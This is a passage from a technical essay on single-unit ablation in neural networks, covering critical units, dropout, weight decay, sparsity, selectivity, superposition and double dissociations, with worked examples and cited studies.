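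In networks with several layers, additional units can even weaken the guarantee. For one failed unit in the first of two hidden layers, the bound in *When Neurons Fail* limits the change in the output to

$$K\,w_2\,N_2\,w_3,$$

where $w_2$ is the largest weight between the hidden layers, $N_2$ is the number of units in the second, $w_3$ is the largest outgoing weight and $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. The bound assumes that activations stay between 0 and 1. If $K$ is 1, both weights are 0.1 and the second layer has 10 units, the output can change by at most 0.1. With 20 units and the same weights, it can change by 0.2. If the weights are half as large in the wider layer, the limit falls to 0.05. Width improves this guarantee only if the weights shrink enough to make up for the additional paths along which an error can spread.

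These are worst-case limits. *Fatal Brain Damage* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin, 2019) instead estimates the average effect, assuming that each unit in a layer fails independently with a small probability $p$. To first order, the expected change in the output is $p$ times the sum of the changes from removing each unit alone. Single removals can therefore be used to estimate the average effect of rare random failures, even though most possible combinations of failures involve more than one unit. For a layer of 50 units, this takes 50 runs instead of $2^{50}$.

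They then proposed an estimate that takes less computation because it requires no removals. It multiplies each unit's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, as if the output changed linearly while the activation fell to zero. This requires the layer to be so wide that each unit's share of the total activation approaches zero, an assumption that a critical unit can easily violate. In the earlier example of a unit that becomes active only when another is removed, the slope is zero, so the estimate predicts no effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested both estimates on networks with about 50 units, trained to predict Boston house prices. Both gave useful predictions, but the one based on actual removals was always better.

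### Why ordinary training leaves units without a backup

Training computes the loss with every unit present. The two-unit XOR network and its eight-unit split have the same output on every input, so the loss doesn't favour either one, even though removing a single unit makes only the two-unit network fail on a whole group of inputs. If gradient descent produces a redundant network, the redundancy is a side effect.

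El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that there is a side effect of this kind. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the output $y$ caused by random failures, and $L$ the loss. They consider the quantity

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\right],$$

which is a first-order estimate of how much the failures would raise the loss, averaged over the inputs. Once gradient descent has converged, slightly shrinking the weights no longer changes the average loss. In a very wide layer, losing a few units has nearly the same effect as slightly shrinking the weights, so $R$ is approximately zero. They offer this as a partial explanation of why neural networks tolerate faults at all.

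The result requires small failure probabilities, smooth activation functions and vanishing shares for individual units. Even then, $R$ is an average, so harm on one group of inputs can cancel a benefit on another. The result guarantees little for a small network such as the two-unit XOR network, which outputs exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, the loss and its derivative are both zero on every input. $R$ is therefore zero, yet removing unit 2 changes the output on (1,1) from 0 to 2.

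Training can also make the margins larger, as in the four-unit design, if the loss keeps falling as a correct score moves further from the threshold. But it can do this by scaling up all the outgoing weights together, which leaves every contribution ratio unchanged.

### Dropout gives redundancy a value

Dropout changes the objective, because the network has to produce good answers while some of its units are missing. For a single score with squared error, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose training drops each unit with probability $p$ and enlarges the activations of the survivors by $1/(1-p)$, so that the average score stays at $s$. If the target is $t$ and unit $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the score, the expected loss is

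$$(s-t)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises large individual contributions, even when they cancel each other. On (1,1), the XOR units contribute 2 and −2 to the output, so the sum of squares is 8. Splitting the units into three and five copies reduces it to about 2.1. The two networks have the same ordinary loss, but the redundant one has a lower dropout loss, so gradient descent tends to favour it.

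El Mhamdi and colleagues show more generally that, to first order in $p$ and in a unit's share of the activation, training with dropout is equivalent to adding $R$ to the loss. But in the same limit, $R$ is also close to zero after ordinary training. $R$ does not include the penalty on squared contributions, which depends on how much the output varies between dropout patterns. That penalty may therefore account for much of the protection that dropout gives small networks, where individual contributions are large.

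In an experiment on MNIST networks with about 100 units, each unit failed with probability 0.05 after training. The experiment covered ten dropout rates from zero to 0.06 and was repeated ten times. More dropout made the networks more resistant to failures but slightly increased their error when intact. Above a rate of about 0.03, there was no further change. Another experiment replaced dropout with a penalty on the estimated variance of the damage, and the resulting networks were about as resilient.

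The best evidence on single-unit removals in very small layers comes from Gutknecht and colleagues. They trained ordinary MNIST networks with five-unit layers, and others in which one randomly chosen unit in one of these layers was switched off at every pass. Removing a unit from that layer after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with at least 2.8% in the ordinary networks. With no units removed, the two kinds of network were almost equally accurate. The layer had five units in both, so its small size did not make the larger losses inevitable.

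Even five units can back one another up, because a backup need not be a copy. Suppose a network has to distinguish four answers, which takes two bits of information. One unit carries the first bit, another carries the second, and a third indicates whether the two bits are equal. Any two of these units determine the answer, so the information survives the loss of any one. Keeping two copies of each bit would take four units instead of three.

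Gutknecht and colleagues measure this property by the average degree of vulnerability, which is the number of units whose individual loss would make a typical piece of information about the right answer unavailable. For three units, the vulnerability is 0 if each holds a full copy of the answer and 3 if the answer can be worked out only from all three together. Their form of dropout reduced the layer's vulnerability by a factor of roughly 100. The number of units that can each supply a typical piece of information on their own rose only moderately in the one layer for which they report the change. This suggests that vulnerability fell partly because the networks spread information over combinations of units.

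A low vulnerability doesn't guarantee that removal will be harmless. The remaining units may contain enough information for the right answer while the frozen weights of the later layers fail to extract it. Dropout helps with this as well, because it trains those later weights on incomplete layers. In the ordinary networks, a unit's own share of the vulnerability did predict the damage from its removal fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.)

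Dropout can also use up capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 hidden units learned three tasks at once, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimated number of distinct features that the networks represented fell by up to half, most sharply in the narrow networks. The paper proposes that each feature has to occupy several units to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. The experiment counted features but did not test the effect of removing a unit, so it supports this account only indirectly.

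This is compatible with the five-unit layers that kept their accuracy. Losing one unit in five is mild compared with a dropout rate of 0.9, and those layers may have had more capacity than they needed to recognise digits. A network that needs all of its capacity would lose some performance.

### Weight decay does not reward spreading

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This could favor redundant units because two outgoing weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one outgoing weight of 2, but a copied unit also needs incoming weights, which add to the penalty.

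Ordinary weight decay gives one critical ReLU unit the same penalty as several units that share its contribution equally, provided that the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. For example, suppose a unit's incoming weights, including the bias, have a total length of 2 (the square root of their summed squares), and its outgoing weight is also 2. Its penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. We can replace it with four units, each with the original incoming weights halved and an outgoing weight of 1. Each new unit contributes a quarter of what the original did, so the output stays the same. Each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the total is still 8. This is the present author's own calculation, but the result holds for ReLU units in general and for any number of copies.

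Bullinaria notes that with weight decay, the scores (the totals at the output units) eventually level off instead of growing indefinitely, although frequent and regular items still end up further from the threshold than the others. Smaller scores do not by themselves mean larger contribution ratios, so whether weight decay makes a particular network more or less fragile has to be measured.

### When more width protects

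Width protects a network against the loss of a single unit only if training uses the extra units in a way that lowers the contribution ratios. For example, adding 98 units with outgoing weights of zero to the XOR network gives it 100 units, but the same two are still critical.

The more the units agree, the faster the ratios fall as units are added. If $n$ units make equal contributions in the same direction, each has a ratio of $1/n$. If their contributions are equal in size but random in sign, the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times one contribution, so the ratio is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reaching a typical ratio of 0.1 therefore takes 10 units if they agree and about 100 if their signs are random, and some inputs will still have margins close to zero. This may partly explain why Bullinaria needed so many more units than the minimum.

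Well-trained wide networks seem to develop useful redundancy. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) examined random groups of units from the last hidden layer. Any group above a critical size could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, and two groups of the same size differed only by small, uncorrelated noise. The paper calls these groups clones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a later account of the experiments, describes 500 random samples for each group size, taken from layers of 512 or 1,024 units. A large enough group had about the same test error as a complete network as wide as the group. If a layer contains several clones, removing one unit harms only one of them, and the others can still support the right answer.

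But wide networks developed clones only when the researchers trained them to maximise their performance. The researchers also kept or discarded units in whole groups, so their experiments don't rule out a single unit whose removal would harm performance on a small set of inputs.

In other wide networks, some units matter much more than others. *Adaptive Width Neural Networks* (2025) tested a network with 83 units on a task called Spiral, removing units one at a time in order of importance. Most of the first 25 removals did major damage, though a few made no difference. Later removals had little effect, with one exception. This network came from a method that adapts the width of its layers, so the pattern may be different in networks of fixed width.

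Width can become a disadvantage when faults corrupt a unit's weights. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compared MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units while flipping random bits in their stored parameters. At a flip rate of one in 100,000, the widest network lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while the narrowest remained robust. Doubling the width of two neighbouring hidden layers quadruples the number of weights between them, so the same flip rate corrupts more weights in a wide network. Each corrupted weight also keeps passing on wrong values, unlike a removed unit, which passes on nothing.

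## How critical units relate to sparse, localised and selective solutions

Sparsity, localisation and selectivity are different properties, and each can be absent from a network that has a critical unit. For example, removing one unit may make a network misread every 4 even if the network is not sparse, the information it uses to recognise 4s is not all in one place, or the unit is not a detector for 4s.

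### Five properties and how to measure them

- *Sparse activation*: each input makes only a few of the hidden units active. One measure is the share of all pairs of unit and input in which the activation is not zero.
- *Sparse weights*: most of the weights are zero, so each unit has only a few working connections.
- *Localisation*: a given part of the behaviour depends on few units. Researchers can measure it by finding the smallest set of units that still does the task when they hold all the others at replacement values, and then checking that the task fails without that set.
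- *Selectivity*: one unit responds to one class and not to others. Morcos and colleagues calculate it from the unit's average activation on each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over all the other classes, the index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit that only one class activates. A unit is critical if its vulnerable set contains all or nearly all of some identifiable group of inputs.

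The group of inputs in the last definition needs a description that does not mention the unit, such as "all the 4s". Otherwise, every unit whose removal causes any errors would count as critical for exactly the inputs where those errors occur.

A unit's selectivity depends only on its activations, so changing its outgoing weights does not change its selectivity index. Its criticality also depends on those weights and on the rest of the network.

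The online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes sparse weights from sparse circuits, in which each of the network's features interacts with only a few others. Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits if each unit counts as a feature, but not if a feature is a pattern across many units.

### Small networks that separate the properties

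In the XOR network, units 1 and 2 are both critical, though unit 1 is active on three of the four inputs and unit 2 on only one. All their incoming weights are nonzero. Their selectivity differs as much as possible. Unit 1 has an activation of 1 on both inputs whose answer is 1, and activations of 0 and 2 on the other two, so it averages 1 for both classes and its selectivity index is 0. Unit 2 has an activation of 0 on both inputs whose answer is 1 and averages 0.5 on the other two, so its index is 1.

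A selective unit can also be dispensable. In the eight-unit version of the XOR network, each of the five copies of unit 2 still has an index of 1, but the network classifies (1,1) correctly after losing any one of them. Removing two copies raises the output for (1,1) to 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, and the network misclassifies it.

Every unit can also be critical when the computation is spread across many units. Suppose a network should output "yes" only if 100 switches are all on. It has one hidden unit per switch, whose activation is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. Every outgoing weight is 1 and the bias is −99.5. With all the switches on, the score is 0.5, and deleting any unit lowers it to −0.5, which changes the output to "no". All 100 units are therefore critical for the only input whose correct output is "yes", although each supplies just 1% of the positive total.

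If we change the bias to −50.5, the same network detects whether a majority of the switches are on. Removing a unit now flips the output only when exactly 51 switches are on, including the unit's own. These cases make up about 9% of the inputs whose correct answer is "yes". The new bias changes the task and the margins, but the activations and weights stay the same, and 99% of the incoming weights are zero in both versions.

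| Unit | Share of inputs on which it is active | Selectivity index | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR unit 1 | 3 in 4 | 0 | Yes |
| XOR unit 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 | Yes |
| One of five copies of XOR unit 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 | No |
| Any unit, when all 100 switches must be on | 1 in 2 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Any unit, when a majority must be on | 1 in 2 | 0.08 | No |

I calculated the values. For the switches, I assumed that each one is on half the time, independently of the others.

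### Do selective units matter more?

These examples show what is possible, but selectivity and damage might still go together in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three trained networks: one with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The last two are convolutional, so they apply each small set of weights at every position in the image. In these networks, a "unit" is a whole *feature map*, the grid of activations that one such set of weights produces.

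One study removed units one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. On MNIST the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted how much removing a unit would hurt. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. The results were similar when the selectivity index was replaced with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes.

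The XOR network shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Unit 1 has an index of 0 and is critical for two inputs, while unit 2 has an index of 1 and is critical for only one. Removing a selective unit can do damage on fewer inputs, so an average over all inputs will tend to rank that unit low.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a single unit affected accuracy on each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop for any single class.

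One unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on a class that makes up 1/365 of the test images lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in that layer caused a loss of over 10 points on at least one class when removed.

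The worst-affected of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate mixed many units, and deleted one coordinate at a time. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than deleting real units did, so the concentration of damage is a property of the units themselves.

Removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class its removal would hurt most. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

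Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, and they describe the two sets of results as compatible. A unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network loses without it, but it predicts fairly well which inputs are affected. Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units might be harmful. Neither experiment can settle that, because both only compared units within already trained networks. To test whether selectivity itself helps or harms, researchers would have to make a network more or less selective and measure how its accuracy changes.

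Few of the units that Zhou and colleagues describe are critical in the strict sense. A 23-point loss of accuracy on youth hostels is severe, but it probably leaves many of those images correctly classified. Removing unit 12 from the small MNIST network lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on most of the four worst-affected digits. Groups of units in the large networks come closer to being critical. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten most damaging units for a class, chosen one after another, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average. Removing ten random units made almost no difference.

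They also trained AlexNet with dropout on whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer, switching off half of them at a time. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class, as expected, since dropout encourages redundancy. But removing a single unit from the layer before it did more damage than it had without dropout, so some of the fragility had moved to that earlier layer.

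### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether fragile networks have learned something different from robust ones. They trained networks on standard image collections with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising it, because nothing in the image predicts it. They then removed units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, since a network cannot generalise from random labels to test images. The networks that had memorised labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on true labels, although a higher proportion of false labels did not always mean an earlier loss.

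One explanation for why removing random units does more harm to a network that stores every example separately is that it needs more of its capacity than a network that finds a rule. A unit removed at random is therefore more likely to be one that the memorising network uses.

The same relationship appeared without false labels. Among 200 networks of identical layout trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, differing only in the random start, the order of the data and the learning rate, the five that generalised best withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. In a further set of 192 networks with 96 different training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. In random draws of 48 settings, the setting with the largest area was among the five best 83% of the time.

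These results can occur without a critical unit. The curves average over random sets of units and over all inputs, so they measure how fragile the network is to removal overall. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels may even be fragile without having any critical units. If the examples that depend on a given unit have nothing in common, the vulnerable set is large but scattered, and it can only be described by listing its members.

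Dropout doesn't remove this difference. Networks trained with dropout on random labels kept their training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate, and soon after that it dropped sharply. Networks trained on true labels stayed accurate until a much larger share had been removed. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network with spare capacity can store just enough copies of what it has memorised to withstand the dropout used in training.

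### A network of 16 units in which nearly everything matters

The *AlgZoo* collection from ARC contains a harder case than the two-unit network described earlier. This network is also recurrent, but it has 16 hidden units and 432 weights: 16 from the input, 256 between the units and 160 from the units to the ten output scores. It takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy.

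After rescaling the units, ARC found a nearly isolated subcircuit consisting of units 2 and 4. If $x$ is the number that the network has just read, their new activations are approximately

$$h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4).$$

Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the sequence starts 3, 5, 4, the two activations are 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Their sums are 3, 5 and 5.

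Units 1, 6 and 7 read from this pair. Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Units 1 and 6 do the same with a maximum that leaves out one earlier number, which is useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time.

In the trained network, those five units have roughly sparse weights, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. ARC could not match most of the trained units with units in the hand-built version.

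Damage to the nearly isolated subcircuit that ARC describes can spread beyond it, because the isolation goes only one way. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen units, but at least three of those units depend on them. In the idealised equations, deleting unit 4 at every step leaves unit 2 with nothing to store, so both stay at zero and units 1, 6 and 7 lose the maximum that they need.

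In a forum comment under ARC's post, Keane sorted most of the network's units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and treated units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Keane also reports that almost every ablation hurt accuracy dramatically, but this evidence is informal and includes no accuracy figures. If it is right, nearly all the units have high removal fragility, even though some of the network's connections are sparse. We still can't tell whether any unit is critical, because Keane doesn't describe which sequences failed. It would be useful to check whether the failures depend on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest, because Keane suggests that the network encodes the answer differently in the two cases.

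### Forcing the weights to be sparse

Training happened to give the 16-unit network some sparse connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) enforced sparsity. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be non-zero.

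The researchers then tested 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit* that could do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. A circuit is made up of single hidden units, single channels in the attention heads, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the numbers that pass between layers. When a sparse model and an ordinary dense one performed equally well on the training data overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

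Sparse weights concentrated each task in a few units. The complete circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One hidden unit in an early layer is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

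If no other part of the model represents the type of quotation mark, the unit that distinguishes the two types has to be critical, because without it the model would get one kind of string wrong. But Gao and colleagues' test removes the whole circuit at once, so it shows localisation but not which single parts the model could do without.

We might expect more critical units in models with sparse weights, because a limit on the number of non-zero weights discourages backup units. Weight decay penalises one ReLU unit and several balanced copies of it equally, but under a limit on non-zero weights, two copies use twice as much of the allowance as one. Gao and colleagues say that sparse weights discourage a model from using more units than it strictly needs for a concept, and backups are not strictly needed.

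Some backups still remain. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal to one channel. Replacing the later signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier one raised the loss by 0.0007 per token (a word or part of one), while deleting the later signal raised it by 0.004. The information was redundant, but later weights had adjusted to the combined strength of both signals.

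Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

The localisation is also in dispute. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the computations the full model performs. A search for the smallest set of units that can do a task may find a set that works only because all the other units are frozen. Gao and colleagues had conceded that holding units at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects the full model's computations.

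Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid having to choose a task in advance. They delete a single weight, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they delete the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then only where it applies. A good rule accounts for at least 75% of the damage, leaves at most 25% unexplained, and covers no more than half of the text. It must also work on ten fresh samples of text.

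| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| The sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, with the same layout and training text | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because they differ only in whether training forced the weights to be sparse. The percentages depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the less strict pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules can refer only to nearby words, so a weight that matters for, say, every mention of a person would count as a failure.

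Each of these rules describes the inputs that depend on one part of the network, which is close to what the definition of criticality requires, but the rules don't give the size of the effect. For example, one weight in the Python model matters when the current word is "import" or "from", and its rule accounts for all of the measured damage. Deleting that weight raises the average loss by only 0.00042. If those words made up 1% of the text, the loss on each would rise by 0.042, which would seldom change the model's prediction. The weight is therefore probably not critical for those inputs, even though they depend on it.

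Hidden units in dense models may have clear roles despite the low figures for those models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the hidden units of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a long list. A unit has many incoming weights, so it may have a describable role even if almost none of the individual weights does.

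### More features than units

So far, each unit has had at most one role, but a network can represent more features than it has units by using overlapping patterns of several units, one pattern for each feature. Researchers call this *superposition*. Gao and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one in which the features would be separate.

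A layer of four units is enough to show how sharing units between features affects an ablation. Four units form six pairs, so we can assign a different pair to each of six unrelated features. When a feature is present, both of its units have an activation of 1. To detect the feature, the next layer adds the two activations and subtracts 1.5. The result is 0.5 if the feature is present. If another feature is present instead, at most one of the two units is active, so the result is −0.5 or less.

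Deleting unit 1 lowers the scores of the three features that use it from 0.5 to −0.5, so the network misses all three every time. It still detects the other three perfectly. The three lost features have nothing in common except their use of unit 1. If the network had six units, one for each feature, removing any one unit would break detection of only one feature.

Using pairs of four units to encode six features works only if the features seldom occur together. If one feature activates units 1 and 2 while another activates units 3 and 4, all four units are active and the network responds as if all six features were present.

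Superposition does not have to make units critical, though. Arrange 110 units in ten rows of eleven, and let each feature use one unit from every row. It is possible to choose 1,331 such patterns so that no two of them share more than two units. If the detector for a feature requires a total above 6, the feature itself gives 10 and any other feature alone gives at most 2. Every unit now serves 121 features. Deleting it lowers the total for each of them from 10 to 9, and the network still detects them all. (Both layers are the present author's own constructions. The patterns in the larger one come from polynomials of degree two or less, counting modulo 11, because two different ones agree in at most two places.)

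In both layers, removing one unit affects many unrelated features. The four-unit layer fails because a feature carried by only two units loses half its signal when either is removed. This is another reason small networks can have critical units. They may have to share units between features but have too few to spread any feature widely.

Forcing the weights to be sparse reduces this sharing but doesn't eliminate it. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses only 9. Gao and colleagues found that some of its parts had the same meaning throughout the training text and others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions.

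Even a unit with one apparent meaning can combine several narrower functions. In the sparse Python model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a hidden unit that is active mostly on numbers. It has nine non-zero incoming weights, and their method produced a separate rule for each. Some of the weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for numbers with two or three digits. In Drori's sparse story model, a unit for verbs of speech has five groups of incoming weights, including some that respond to punctuation and some that suppress the unit on verbs of thinking. Removing either unit would remove all its functions at once, but removing a single weight can separate them.

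## What a selective failure reveals about the learned solution

When the loss of one unit makes a network misread nearly every 4 and hardly any 3, it is tempting to call that unit the network's "4 detector". The argument behind the name has three steps:

1. Removing unit $u$ destroys performance on group A and spares group B.
2. So this network needs $u$ for A and not for B.
3. So $u$ computes or represents A.

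The failure on A shows that the network needs $u$ for A, but only with the replacement value that the researcher used and with every other weight as training left it. Under those conditions, the claim does little more than restate the result. It leaves open whether the network would still need the unit after retraining, and whether another replacement value would move the failure to other inputs, as happens in the XOR network. The claim that the network does not need $u$ for B is just as narrow, because the unit may contribute to every correct answer on B, as long as the margins there exceed its contributions.

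A network can depend on a unit for A even if the unit carries no information about A or anything else, so this dependence alone does not show what the unit does.

### A critical unit that never changes

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on every input, because its incoming weights are all zero and its bias is 1. Its outgoing weight is also 1. The right answer is "yes" on A inputs and "no" on B inputs, and the rest of the network gives A inputs a score of −0.5 and B inputs a score of −1.5. The constant unit raises these to 0.5 and −0.5, so the network gets everything right. Without the unit, the scores are −0.5 and −1.5, and the network gets every A input wrong and every B input right. (The example is the present author's own.)

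The failure is completely selective, but the unit's activation is the same on every input, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. The rest of the network does that, and the unit only shifts the scores so that the threshold separates them. Holding the unit at its average activation would change nothing, because its activation never varies.

The digit network with unit 12 had no biases. In such a network, a hidden unit that is about equally active on every image can act as a bias, and gradient descent may well train one to do so. The accuracy figures for unit 12 cannot rule out that it plays this role.

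### Rules and exceptions in a network with 16 hidden units

Psychologists faced the same problem earlier with brain injuries. Some patients lose the ability to read words with irregular spellings but can still read invented words aloud, and others show the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite deficits a *double dissociation*, and they have traditionally taken it as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate parts, or *modules*. A single deficit might only mean that one task is harder, but difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns.

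Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in networks without built-in modules. A typical network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs, and it learned all 256 patterns of eight binary digits. The rule was to copy the input, except that the network had to flip the last three digits when the first four were 1111 or 0000. That made 224 rule patterns and 32 exceptions, and each exception appeared twice as often in training as each rule pattern. The table gives some of the strongest dissociations they found in this network.

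| Damage | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Hidden unit 2 removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection cut | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different input connection cut | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights scaled down together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Bullinaria and Chater hold that a small network can contain a few crucial units that strongly affect the output but perform no identifiable function on their own, and in particular not the function that the dissociation suggests. They therefore reject labeling unit 1 the exception unit and unit 2 the rule unit, as one might from these figures alone. They observed that some of the errors on exceptions fell on digits that the network only had to copy, which supports their view. If the damage had removed a mechanism for handling exceptions, the errors should have fallen on the three digits that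 need flipping.

They also call the double dissociations "quite weak", especially where performance on the rule patterns fell more. Unit 1 is not clearly critical for the exceptions either, since the network still got half of them right without it. Half of the exceptions begin with 1111 and half with 0000, so unit 1 might be critical for one of those halves, but an error rate cannot show which patterns failed.

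Statistical significance was also a poor guide. Bullinaria and Chater compared errors on the two groups in networks with random weights, which should get about half of the output digits wrong in both. Out of 10,000 cases, 85 showed a difference that their chi-squared test rated as less likely than 1 in 10,000, when chance should produce about one. This is probably because the test treats errors as independent, but the exceptions all share one of two beginnings and tend to go wrong together. When they defined the groups by a parity rule instead, they found far fewer dissociations than chance predicts. The way a researcher divides the inputs can therefore create or hide a selective failure even in a network that has learned nothing.

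Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on the same task and found more support for inferring a unit's function from the deficit its removal causes. They removed each of the 16 hidden units in turn. In an average network, about five removals did more harm to the exceptions, about four did more harm to the rule patterns, and the rest harmed both about equally or did no harm. They then examined the activations in one network. Ten units encoded single digits of the input, and removing them tended to affect the rule patterns. Three encoded the special beginnings, and removing them hurt the exceptions. The last three had no interpretable pattern of activity, and removing them did no substantial damage.

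The deficit caused by removing a unit can therefore match what the unit encodes. But Medler and colleagues established the match by examining the activations, and could not have done so from the deficits alone. Their network was also unusual in that its units used a bell-shaped activation function, which responds most strongly when the weighted sum of the inputs is near one particular value.

On a second task, the errors caused by removing a unit did not fully match the unit's tuning, even in a network of that kind. Nine hidden units learned to classify logical arguments built on "if … then", "or" and "not both … and". The activations of unit H5 showed that it was tuned to both "if … then" and "not both … and", but removing it caused errors on every type of "if … then" problem and none on the others. An observer who saw only those errors would have called it the "if … then" unit. Medler and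 colleagues measured a unit's specialisation by the variance of its activation. In a comparable network with the more common S-shaped activation function, this variance had no significant relationship with the number of errors caused by removing the unit. That result is weak evidence because it comes from one network with nine units.

### What counts as a distributed network

According to Bullinaria and Chater, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice objected in 1988 that earlier demonstrations of dissociation used networks so small that individual units and connections played an important part in the working of the whole. He thought this was unlikely in more realistic networks, and saw no suggestion yet that two lesions in a "properly distributed network" could produce a strong double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater's own network does not count as properly distributed by this criterion, even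 though it had twice as many hidden units as the task required.

The 1993 paper left open whether double dissociations would survive in larger networks. By 1999, Bullinaria had reported that they did not. As he and Chater made their networks more distributed, so that contribution ratios fell below 1, the cases in which damage hurt regular items more disappeared, leaving only those in which it hurt irregular items first.

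By Shallice's criterion, a network with a critical unit is not a fair model of a brain. This matters more to neuropsychologists than to anyone studying a small network for its own sake, because the criterion doesn't help explain what the critical unit does.

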